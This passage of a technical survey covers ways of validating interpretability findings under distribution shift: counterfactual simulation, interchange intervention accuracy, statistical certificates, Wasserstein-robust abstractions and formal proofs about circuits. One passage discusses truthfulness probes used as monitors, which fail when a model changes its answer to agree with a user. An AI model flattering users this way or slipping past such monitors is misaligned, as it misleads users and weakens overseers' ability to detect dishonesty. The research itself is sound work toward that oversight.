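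Even the gain on Qwen came mainly from recognising problems on which Qwen's verdicts are unreliable. When Campos and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 after a change of language. The scores can therefore help decide which problems need proper testing, but they are little help in choosing between programs for the same problem.

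These results are far weaker than those of Huang, Tao and colleagues, but the models were also much worse at the task. Their verdicts were right only 57–74% of the time, averaged over correct and incorrect programs. A model that often misjudges programs may have no single reliable way of judging them, and counterfactual simulation would then have little to check. Requiring single-word answers also put gpt-oss at a disadvantage, since its accuracy on a sample of programs rose from 62% to 68% when it could reason first.

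### A high IIA with poor predictions

Huang, Tao and colleagues found that maps with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, as measured by AUC-ROC, but that the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some states in early layers had a high IIA and still predicted errors poorly.

They suggest that the model computes these early variables easily, whether or not its final answer is right. IIA on correctly answered prompts can't reveal this problem, because it shows only that a state controls the answer when the model succeeds. An error predictor also needs the state to differ when the model fails.

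Suppose each prompt gets a single swap, which either produces the expected answer or doesn't. Two invented states could then have these results:

| State | Swaps that succeed, right answers | Swaps that succeed, wrong answers | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 98% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Later layer | 95% | 20% | 0.88 |

The early state has the higher IIA on correctly answered prompts, but it is almost useless for predicting errors.

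Campos and colleagues found that high IIA did not ensure good error prediction in gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, IIA was between 0.91 and 0.95, yet value probing on other programming languages scored only 0.52–0.58, no better than with a random subspace of the same size. In layers 11 and 13, IIA was only 0.54–0.64, but value probing scored 0.56–0.68. In Qwen, however, layers with an IIA of 0.95 did predict errors. The researchers could not have told from IIA alone which of these layers to use, so they chose layers by testing predictions on held-out data.

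Dormant pathways can also produce a high IIA. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, researchers added such pathways to four language models. On a pronoun task, 81–100% of the successful swaps that DAS found depended mainly on these pathways when they activated individual neurons outside their usual range. If a map relies on such a pathway, a new prompt can pass the check even though the model didn't use the hypothesised mechanism to answer it.

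### A correct variable followed by an error

Whether counterfactual simulation detects an error depends on where the error occurs and where the expected value comes from. For example, a prompt might ask for the country of Nagoya after two examples from Suriname.

Suppose the model's state on a new prompt correctly encodes Japan, but a later step goes wrong and the model answers Suriname. If researchers insert this state into verified prompts, the model answers Japan. This differs from its answer to the new prompt, so the new prompt gets a low score, which correctly flags the error.

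Suppose the model's state wrongly encodes China, and the model answers China. The mechanism worked normally from that value, and the verified prompts also produce China, so the prompt gets a high score.

If the researchers had taken the expected value from the input instead, both results would be reversed:

| What happened on the new prompt | Expected value from the model's answer | Expected value from the input |
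|---|---|---|
| Right variable, later error | Error detected | Error missed |
| Wrong variable, no later error | Error missed | Error detected |

Using both comparisons would catch both errors. But anyone who has a complete high-level model and can work out the right value from the input can also work out the right answer and compare it directly with the language model's answer. This is possible for IOI and price comparison, so the score of 0.997 on Chinese names is better evidence about the mechanism than about the method's practical value. The check is more useful when the right answer is unknown, but researchers then have to use the language model's own answer, and the check can miss clearly encoded mistakes.

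The results on multiple-choice questions may be weak partly because a model that makes an algebra mistake and chooses the third option can encode "third" in its state as clearly as when the third option is right. The high scores on the city task suggest that most errors there did disturb the link between the variable and the answer.

The check also misses some errors that arise in later layers, because if those layers always turn a particular value into the wrong answer, they will do so in the verified prompts as well. It can also give a false alarm if the model stores the variable somewhere else on the new prompt, because the map then copies the wrong part of a state that led to the right answer. Because DAS finds only linear subspaces, the check may not work for variables that the model stores non-linearly.

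### Predictive states that don't produce the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues argue that only states the model uses to produce its answer can reliably predict its behaviour. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found an exception in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. A network could classify the training data correctly either by counting opening and closing brackets or by checking that they were properly nested. To see which rule each network had learned, they tested it on strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but incorrect nesting.

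In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Li and colleagues could observe this on ordinary strings, and networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. Yet when they ablated attention in networks with the most common type of these heads, the networks followed the rule more closely, so the heads had been interfering with it.

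In the same experiments, ablating attention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had large effects on the new strings. An ablation on familiar inputs can therefore reveal little about unfamiliar ones.

This prediction differs from Huang, Tao and colleagues' because it concerns which rule a network has learned. Li and colleagues discovered the pattern by comparing many networks trained on the same task, which someone with a single large language model can't do. Knowing the general rule also wouldn't identify the individual prompts on which the model fails.

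The relation between prediction and causal role also matters for detecting dishonesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B to distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, mostly worked on other kinds, such as logic or events in novels. But they were close to chance, at about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user.

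A probe trained on all these cases together worked on all of them, so a general direction existed. But when Ying and colleagues moved the model's states along such general directions, its answers became slightly worse, while moving them along directions specific to one kind of truth improved the answers. Someone who chose a monitor's direction only by its effect on the answers might therefore miss the one that best detects lies across different settings.

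Ying and colleagues did not use counterfactual simulation, and there seems to be no published test of it on deception or on agreeing with users. The closest is the unlearning task, which tests whether a model follows an instruction to withhold information. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 on that task's rephrased prompts and did worse than confidence on longer passages.

### From a score to a warning

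Counterfactual simulation gives no guarantee in advance about prompts of a certain kind. Somebody has to run it on each new prompt, and a low score then suggests that the mechanism found on the original prompts is missing or has changed. A system could respond by withholding the answer or passing the prompt to a person. (*Inside-Out* applies a related idea to image models, using their circuits to estimate how well a model performs on data without known answers.)

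Using the score as a warning requires a threshold, and AUC-ROC doesn't show what fraction of the warnings will be correct. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. In a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 80% of the flagged answers are wrong. On the longer unlearning passages, the model is right 96% of the time, so 1,000 prompts produce 40 wrong answers and 960 right ones. The threshold would flag 32 of the wrong answers and 192 of the right ones, so only 14% of the warnings would be correct.

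A shift can also change the scores themselves. If the new wording lowers every score by the same amount, right answers still rank above wrong ones as often as before, and AUC-ROC stays the same. But a threshold chosen on the original prompts would flag more right answers as wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues ranked answers separately within each shift, so their results don't show whether one threshold would work across several. Choosing a new threshold for each shift would require knowing the correct answers to some of the shifted prompts.

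## Statistical certificates for a declared input distribution

Unlike counterfactual simulation, a statistical certificate gives a guarantee in advance, but only for an average over an input distribution that the researcher must declare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops such certificates for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and for circuits.

### A lower bound from 1,000 independent pairs

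Suppose a researcher fixes an alignment map, then draws 1,000 pairs of base and source independently from the declared distribution. After 950 of the swaps, the network and the high-level model agree. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n independent scores between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

`IIA  ≥  observed share  −  √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )`

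For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.00/2,000), or 0.039, so the lower bound is about 0.91. The 5% is the risk of drawing an unlucky sample that puts the bound above the true IIA. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the network works. (For scores that are only right or wrong, an exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of about 0.94.)

Asiaee writes the certified quantity in a general form:

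`θ  =  E over X from D and I from Π of  Y(X, I)`

The base input X is drawn from D, the declared distribution of inputs. The intervention I is drawn from Π, the declared distribution of interventions, and consists of a source input, which has its own declared distribution, and a random choice of which variables to swap. (Asiaee calls the base the "source" and the source the "donor".) Y is any score between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the two outputs disagree and 0 when they agree, IIA is 1 − θ.

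The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the map before drawing the test pairs. If the researcher uses the same pairs to pick the best of several maps, Asiaee's simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With ten maps, this lowers the bound for the chosen map only from 0.91 to 0.90.

### 992 pairs from 32 inputs

Collecting only 32 inputs and pairing each with all the others saves effort and gives 992 ordered pairs, nearly as many as before, but the pairs are no longer independent.

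Suppose 5% of inputs break every swap they take part in, and all other swaps succeed. The true IIA is 0.95², or 0.90. A sample of 32 inputs contains none of the bad ones with probability 0.95³², or 19%. In that case all 992 swaps succeed, and a researcher who treats them as independent gets a lower bound of 0.96. A bound that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is then wrong 19% of the time.

*Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) sets out Hoeffding's bound for averages over all pairs. If n inputs are split into n/2 pairs with no input in common, the average over all such splits equals the average over all pairs, so the margin is the same as for n/2 independent pairs. With 32 inputs, there are 16 such pairs and the margin is 0.31, so 95% agreement gives a lower bound of only 0.64.

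Using each prompt once doesn't help if the prompts come in families, such as sentences from one template. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Drawing 1,000 random pairs with replacement from the same 32 prompts makes the pairs independent, but the declared distribution then contains only those 32 prompts, so the certificate covers no others.

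### Stopping when the result looks good

Hoeffding's bound also requires the researcher to choose n in advance. In practice, people look at the score after a few hundred swaps and decide whether to continue. Each look gives them another chance to stop when the score is high by luck.

Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, ran 1,000 simulations with survey data in which the true effect was zero. In each, they applied an ordinary 5% significance test after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The test found an effect at some point in about 35% of the simulations. An anytime-valid test, which allows for repeated looks, did so in fewer than 5%.

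The anytime-valid counterpart of a confidence interval is a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂ and so on with

`P( θ lies in Cₙ for every n )  ≥  1 − δ`

A confidence sequence has this guarantee for all n simultaneously, so the researcher can stop sampling at any time, whereas an ordinary confidence interval has it only for a single n chosen in advance.

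Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, giving stopping point n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). At n = 1,000, the two-sided margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a two-sided Hoeffding interval computed once. Howard and colleagues' better constructions are at most twice as wide as a standard interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

### Betting against each possible IIA

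Asiaee's other version comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). For each possible IIA, m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every swap at odds that would be fair if m were the true value:

`capital(m)  =  product over swaps t of  ( 1 + λₜ · (Bₜ − m) )`

Bₜ is 1 if swap t succeeds and 0 if it fails. The size of the bet, λₜ, may depend only on earlier swaps. If m is the true IIA, the game is fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the confidence sequence keeps every m whose gambler has less than 20 units.

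With m = 0.90 and a bet of ½, the largest Asiaee allows, each success multiplies the capital by 1.05, so 62 successes in a row raise it above 20 and rule out 0.90. A failure multiplies it by 0.55, which cancels about 12 successes. In Asiaee's experiments, an abstraction identical to the network needed 64 swaps to certify an IIA of 0.90 by betting, and 889 with the anytime Hoeffding version.

### Choosing the next swap after seeing failures

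Researchers who find a swap that fails often want to test more like it, but this biases a plain average. Suppose 90% of swaps are of a kind that always succeeds and 10% are of a kind that succeeds half the time, so IIA is 0.95. If half of the tests come from the second kind, the plain average is 0.75.

Weighting each result by its target frequency divided by its test frequency corrects this. The easy swaps get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the difficult ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2:

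`0.5 × 1.8 × 1  +  0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5  =  0.95`

Asiaee keeps the weights small by always drawing a fixed share of interventions from the declared distribution. The rest may be chosen by any rule based on past results. With a share of 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The bases always come from D.

Adaptive sampling, which was guided by earlier failures, didn't speed up certification. For an abstraction with an IIA of about 0.92, it took a median of 3,800 swaps to certify that the IIA was at least 0.90, while random sampling took 1,217. Random sampling also had the lower median for showing that an IIA of about 0.55 was below 0.70, at 88 swaps against 118, although Asiaee considers adaptive sampling more useful for exposing poor abstractions. Each median comes from only five runs.

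### Certified digits and certified names

In the main experiment, Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and each test swapped every retained unit with probability p:

| How the network was simplified | IIA at p = 0.5 | IIA at p = 0.1 | Swaps to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1, Hoeffding | Same, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
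| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing the least variable units | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Removing random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

Betting makes certification practical, but the drop between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 matters more here. The networks and the image distribution are the same in both columns, yet one could certify all three simplifications at 0.90 with a declared p of 0.1 but none with p = 0.5.

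Asiaee also studied sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). The score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that returns when the heads' activations from the original prompt replace their activations from an altered prompt. Every set had an average score between 0.959 and 0.972. Certifying an average of at least 0.90 for the 13 heads took 102 samples with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding.

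These certificates cover ordinary IOI prompts. The sentences with a repeated "Mary", on which the published circuit overstated the model's preference, are outside the declared distribution. This kind of error would also not show up in Asiaee's score, because the score caps recovery at 1.

Asiaee tested the method by repeating one evaluation 500 times, checking the interval after every 10 samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a preselected value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of the runs.

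Asiaee states that a certificate holds for a given score and distribution, and recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions. The experiments never change the input distribution after certification. The method also does not establish that an abstraction captures the network's causal structure, since the flexible maps that scored almost 100% on untrained language models could have earned certificates too. A certificate for a finished circuit does not show that the search would find the same circuit again. This is a concern because Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the input data can produce very different circuits.

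### When some of the inputs are new

How much of a certificate survives a shift follows from an elementary calculation, which is not in Asiaee's paper. Suppose a share e of deployment inputs is new, while the others are distributed as before. If bases and sources are drawn independently, both are old with probability (1 − e)², and IIA on those swaps is unchanged. The remaining swaps, a share of 2e − e², involve at least one new input, and the old tests place no limit on them. They could all fail or all succeed, so

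`(1 − e)² · old IIA   ≤   new IIA   ≤   (1 − e)² · old IIA  +  2e − e²`

For an old IIA of 0.95:

| Share of new inputs | Lowest possible IIA | Highest possible IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

The figures in the table are based on a known old IIA. If we only have the certified lower bound of 0.91, the guaranteed minimum at 10% new inputs is 0.81 × 0.91, or about 0.74. When only the bases change and the sources still come from the old distribution, the losses are smaller, because the factor is 1 − e instead of (1 − e)². For example, if the old IIA is 0.95 and 10% of the bases are new, the new IIA is between 0.855 and 0.955.

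Using the bound requires an estimate of e, which in turn requires a way to recognise new inputs. The bound also assumes that the old inputs keep their relative frequencies.

### Reweighting the old swaps

If those frequencies change but no new kinds of input appear, the old results can still give an estimate for the new distribution. Each tested pair gets the product of two weights, one for its base and one for its source:

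`w(x)  =  P_new(x) / P_old(x)`

In the invented language model, swaps succeed 99% of the time when both prompts are short and 40% of the time otherwise. Its IIA was 0.88 with 90% short prompts. If the share of short prompts falls to 50%, each short prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each long one 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each swap's weight is the product of its two prompts' weights. The expected weighted average of the old results is 0.55, which is the correct IIA for the new mixture.

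The estimate is much less precise than the original. Only about 10 of the 1,000 old pairs consist of two long prompts, but each has a weight of 25, so together they represent a quarter of the new swaps. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, from 0.039 to 0.97, which makes the bound too wide to be useful. A rough calculation from the variance gives a margin of 0.09. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) recommends variance-based bounds for this reason, and gives an example in which most weights are 5 but the largest possible weight is 1,000. Capping the weights also reduces the noise, but *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) points out that researchers then have to account for the bias this introduces.

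Weighting by length also assumes that the long prompts in deployment resemble the long prompts in the test. If the long deployment prompts are in another language, the weights correct for the change in length but not the change in language. Weighting by the exact text would avoid this assumption, but nobody knows how likely each possible prompt is.

Reweighting fails completely when the old distribution gives some new inputs a probability of zero. If the test contained only short prompts, the weight of a long prompt would be 0.5/0, and there would be no result to multiply by it. The old swaps then cover a quarter of the new ones, and the new IIA could be anywhere from 0.25 to almost 1. More short prompts would not narrow this range. In the two-input puzzle, likewise, no weighting of the results on equal inputs reveals that the wrong map fails on unequal ones. (Asiaee's adaptive sampling avoids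 the problem because the researcher controls the interventions and can make sure that every kind has a chance of selection.)

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) certifies untested interventions, but it has to assume that the true model is among its candidates. Without such an assumption, the alternative is to draw new pairs from deployment. A fresh sample of 1,000 pairs gives the same margin of 0.039 however the inputs have changed. This requires a way to read the high-level model's variables from each input, but not the right answers. The result remains valid until the inputs change again.

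### One chosen input

Even without distribution shift, a bound on average accuracy guarantees nothing about a particular input. IIA can be 0.91 even if 4.6% of inputs fail in every swap that includes them, because the chance that neither of a swap's two inputs comes from that group is 0.954², or about 0.91. A single prompt can be so rare that its failures have no visible effect on IIA.

The certificate is useful to someone who will run many swaps on inputs drawn from D and cares about the total number of failures. It doesn't show whether the abstraction holds on a particular prompt, or on one chosen by an adversary. That would take a worst-case guarantee or a proof that covers every input.

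## Guarantees over sets of distributions and over every input

Researchers can extend a guarantee beyond one declared distribution either by fitting an alignment map whose error stays low on every distribution close to the original, or by proving from the weights how the network behaves on every input in a given set.

### One map for every nearby distribution

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, take the first approach. Their causal models have exogenous variables, whose values come from outside because no rule in the model computes them. Every other variable is a function of its causes plus one exogenous variable:

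`Xᵢ  =  fᵢ(causes of Xᵢ)  +  Uᵢ`

The environment is the joint distribution of the exogenous variables. A shift changes the environment but not the rules. In a trained network, the weights determine the rules and the input is the only exogenous variable, so the environment is the input distribution.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two environments are, by the least movement that turns one into the other:

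`W(P, Q)  =  √( average squared distance moved, under the cheapest rearrangement )`

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen radius ε of the original. It includes distributions with inputs that never occurred in the test, which reweighting old results cannot cover. If every input is 0 and 1% of them move to 10, the 2-Wasserstein distance is √(0.01 × 10²) = 1, the same as if all of them moved to 1.

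Felekis and colleagues look for the map T that does best in the worst environment inside the ball:

`min over T  of  max over environments within ε  of  average error over interventions`

The high-level model has its own exogenous variables, so it has its own ball. The error is the squared difference between the result of intervening and then translating and the result of translating and then intervening. The algorithm alternates between shifting the samples, within the permitted total, to increase the error and adjusting T to reduce it. A radius of 0 gives the ordinary search for a map, and an infinite radius would require the map to work in every environment.

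### Choosing the radius and bounding the error

A theorem in the paper gives a radius within which the true environment lies with a chosen probability, provided extreme values are rare enough. With N samples and d > 2 variables, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many samples. That is 64 times as many for six variables, and 2³⁰⁷² times as many for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values.

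This radius covers only the gap between the samples and the distribution they came from. If the inputs in deployment come from a different distribution, the radius has to be larger, and someone has to judge how much larger.

The second theorem limits the worst error inside the ball. For one intervention, and dividing by the number of samples, it says

`worst average squared error  ≤  ( ε_high  +  m  +  ε_low · ‖T‖ )²`

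Here m is the root-mean-square mismatch on the original samples, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a change. When m = 1, ‖T‖ = 2 and both radii are 0.5, the limit is (0.5 + 1 + 1)² = 6.25, compared with an error of 1 on the original samples.

The formula adds each shift to the variables' final values without recalculating the variables that depend on them. In a deep network, a small change to the input can grow from layer to layer, so the limit could be too optimistic.

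### Results on lung cancer, batteries and coloured digits

Felekis and colleagues tested their method on small artificial models, including a six-variable simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, and on data from battery manufacturing and images of coloured digits. They added noise to the test data or broke one of the method's assumptions. Lower errors are better:

| Test | Radius 0 | Best other method | Radius from the theorem | Best radius |
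|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, noise | 320 | 357 | 297 | 268 |
| Digits, noise | 22,201 | 471 | 215 | 48 |
| Linear lung cancer model, some interventions matched wrongly | 306 | 360 | 459 | 304 |
| Digits rotated by 30 degrees (relative error) | 1,781% | 277% | 102% | 28% |

The gains on noisy digits are large. On the battery data, the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, and on the lung cancer model, using the theorem's radius gave worse results than using no robustness. On rotated digits, the theorem's radius did no better than a map that ignored the image and always gave the average answer, which would have a relative error of at most 100%.

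The results in the last column are better than a user should expect, because they use the best radius, which nobody would know in advance. The theorem's radius was too small for the linear lung cancer model (0.11, where 4 worked best) and too large for the digits (61.69, where 20 worked best). On clean data from the linear models, the ordinary search was slightly more accurate than the robust one.

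None of these experiments abstracts the computation inside a trained neural network. The digit experiment uses a trained encoder network to compress each image to 64 numbers, but those numbers are only the targets that the map has to predict from the pixels.

Some of the method's requirements would be easy to meet for a network. It needs the causal graph, which the architecture gives exactly, and it uses linear maps, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does. But it also assumes that the exogenous variables are independent, which the words of a sentence are not.

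### What a nearby prompt would be

Defining a Wasserstein ball for a language model requires a distance between prompts, such as the number of words that differ. With that distance, a ball of radius 1 allows one changed word in every prompt, or ten changed words in 1% of them.

This is easy to calculate, but it fits the task badly. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave" changes one word and reverses the right answer. Translating the sentence keeps the answer the same but changes nearly every word, so a ball large enough to include the translation would include almost any prompt of that length. Distances between the vectors that represent the prompts inside a model might track meaning better, but the ball would then depend on how that model represents text and would contain points that no text produces.

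Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a count of edits in a different way, as a distance between datasets. They address the worry that a slightly different dataset would have led to a different circuit. Their method runs a circuit search on many random subsamples, each of which drops every example with probability p. It keeps a component if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, excludes it if the share that leave it out exceeds τ, and otherwise abstains. With high confidence, each decision to keep or exclude a component then stays the same after up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

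`r  =  log(1.5 − τ) / log(p),  rounded down`

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The certificate covers which components belong to the circuit, not what the circuit does on new inputs. Anani and colleagues found that certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones on shifted images, but this measurement does not guarantee anything about other shifts.

### Every sequence of four numbers

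Proofs about every input start from the weights instead. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run each model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%.

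Gross and colleagues could enumerate every input only for sequences of length four or less. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) also argues against enumeration on the grounds that a list of every input and output is no simpler than the network it describes.

A shorter proof needs some understanding of the mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to into the output. In [10, 25, 40, 7], the number 40 therefore gets over 100 million times as much attention as 25. The proof uses the structure of this calculation to replace many inputs with a few worst cases:

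1. Attention produces a weighted average of what each number contributes. A mixture of 10 and 25 therefore can't do more harm to the right answer than the worse of the two would do alone.
2. So the proof replaces [10, 25, 40, 7] with simpler sequences that have the same largest and last numbers, such as [10, 10, 40, 7] and [25, 25, 40, 7], and takes the worst order for each.
3. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original sequence. Otherwise the proof counts the original as wrong.

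The simpler sequences contain at most three different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. By also reusing intermediate results, the proof cuts the computation by a factor of about 4 million and still guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%. Most of the lost accuracy comes from sequences that the model gets right but the proof cannot verify.

### Shorter proofs with looser bounds

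Even shorter proofs have to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and treat the rest of the attention calculation as noise. To remain valid, they assume that the noise always takes the value that reduces the model's performance most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
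| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| No search over combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in whether they use a trick for adding up worst cases. Suppose a sum has two parts, y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z is 0 or 0.1. The sum is never below 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −10, because the first part is lowest at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. The trick is to first subtract the second part's average over z, 0.05 − y, from the second part and add it to the first. The parts become 0.05 and z − 0.05, and their lowest values add up to 0.

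The bound also depends on how accurate the explanation is. At the same proof length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models in which the size of the numbers dominated attention more strongly. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this relationship to compare explanations of another kind of network, and shows that its own explanation gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations do.

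This kind of proof bounds average accuracy by proving the model right on individual sequences, so unlike a statistical certificate, it gives guarantees about particular inputs. A bound of 95.31% leaves about 790,000 sequences unproven, but the model is provably right on each of the others, even if an adversary picks it. When the input distribution changes, one can recalculate the bound by adding up the new probabilities of the sequences on which the model is proven right.

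### Errors that multiply through the layers

The main obstacle to guarantees for deeper networks is that worst-case errors grow. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the individual errors were small. But assuming that these errors combined in the worst possible way gave a bound orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

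Proofs also take a lot of work to write by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features that describes several layers at once. For each layer l, the proof limits the difference between the network's real state and the dictionary's version of it:

`error(l)  ≤  K · error(l − 1)  +  new error at layer l`

K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference in its input. If K is 3 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 can grow to about 590, not counting any new errors added along the way. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the whole model.

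### Circuits certified over a region

A more modest goal is to cover all inputs in a small region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that match the full network on every image close to a listed one:

`| circuit(z) − network(z) |  ≤  δ   for every z within ε of a listed image`

There are infinitely many such images, so nobody can run them all. Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input. They use a verifier, a program that calculates from the weights which outputs are possible, to check that the circuit's output can never differ from the network's by more than δ. Their search removes a component only if the smaller circuit still passes this check.

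| Images | Circuits found by sampling that hold over the whole region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The search guarantees that every certified circuit holds over the region. The more informative result is how often the sampled circuits fail, even though they are only slightly smaller. On traffic signs, for example, the sampled circuits averaged 28.9 filters and the certified ones 29.6.

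A second certificate covers cases where the components outside the circuit take the values they have on any input in the region, much as in a swap. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average passed this test in only 33–63% of cases.

The networks are small image classifiers of the kind that researchers use to compare verifiers, and the certified circuits contain about 5 to 66 neurons or filters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The regions are also so narrow that they include slightly altered copies of a listed traffic sign image but probably not a new photograph of the same sign.

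### A proof for a language model changed to allow one

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applies this kind of proof to language models. Somani used a solver, a program that either proves a logical claim or finds a counterexample, to check a model's circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets. The model had about 8,000 parameters, and each task had 128 possible inputs.

In GPT-2 Small, ordinary circuit discovery repeatedly produced circuits that narrowly failed on fresh prompts. One sparse circuit for brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to find it, but on only 247 of 256 fresh ones. A new search on 512 prompts produced a circuit that got 255 of 256 right. The first bracket circuit to make no errors on fresh prompts was tested on 512 of them and contained all 144 of the model's attention heads.

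Somani therefore changed the model. He removed its normalisation steps, which are hard to express in a proof, and replaced the attention patterns of two heads with short programs. The final circuit for quotation marks needs only one of these heads and has three connections. The solver verified in 67 seconds that this circuit chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the prompts could also check this, but the proof also shows that no change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final state can alter the choice.

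The result applies to the altered model and the listed prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. The circuit isn't the model's only route to the answer, since the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after both program heads were removed.

### Evidence from samples and evidence from weights

The approaches differ in what they ask the user to assume and in what they cost:

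| Method | Main assumption | Guarantee | Cost and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felekis and colleagues | The new distribution lies inside the ball | A limit on the average error of the map | Cheap, but not yet tried on a network's own calculation |
| Gross and colleagues | Every input belongs to the declared set | A minimum accuracy | A handwritten proof for 8,300 weights |
| Hadad and colleagues | Inputs stay close to listed images | Circuit and network nearly agree on each input | 3 to 90 minutes per circuit, small image classifiers |
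| Somani | Inputs are on the list | The circuit makes the right choice on each prompt | 67 seconds, but only after changing the model |

The Wasserstein method still starts from samples. It extends its bound to other inputs by assuming a limit on how much the error can change with distance from the samples. A network that doubles a number and adds 1 up to 1,000, but outputs 0 from 1,001 onwards, would violate this assumption in the single step from 1,000 to 1,001.

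A proof uses the weights to derive the network's output for an untested input such as 1,001, so it doesn't have to assume that the network behaves similarly on nearby inputs. Two networks that give identical results on every tested input can still have different weights, so the limit on what samples can distinguish doesn't apply to proofs.

In an ordinary test, the evidence has to support the claim that the head attends to the largest number. The proof uses this abstraction only as a guide to which inputs to group together and which parts to treat as noise. If the claim were wrong, the worst cases would be worse and the guaranteed accuracy would fall, but the guarantee would still be true.

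A proof still holds only for the inputs it covers. In the puzzle where the two input values are always equal, one can prove that the wrong explanation fits both permitted inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1). An attempt to prove the same for all four possible inputs would fail at (1, 0), even if nobody had run the network on that input.

Gross and colleagues prove that their models are accurate, which is a weaker claim than that a high-level model describes them under swaps. Their method allows other scores, so it could use agreement after a swap instead. Each case would then be a pair of sequences, and checking them all by brute force would take 64⁸ swaps, or about 281 trillion. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has far more possible inputs, about 10⁴⁷ for ten-token prompts alone. Any proof covering all of them would have to be extremely compact, and such proofs currently give no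 useful bound for language models.

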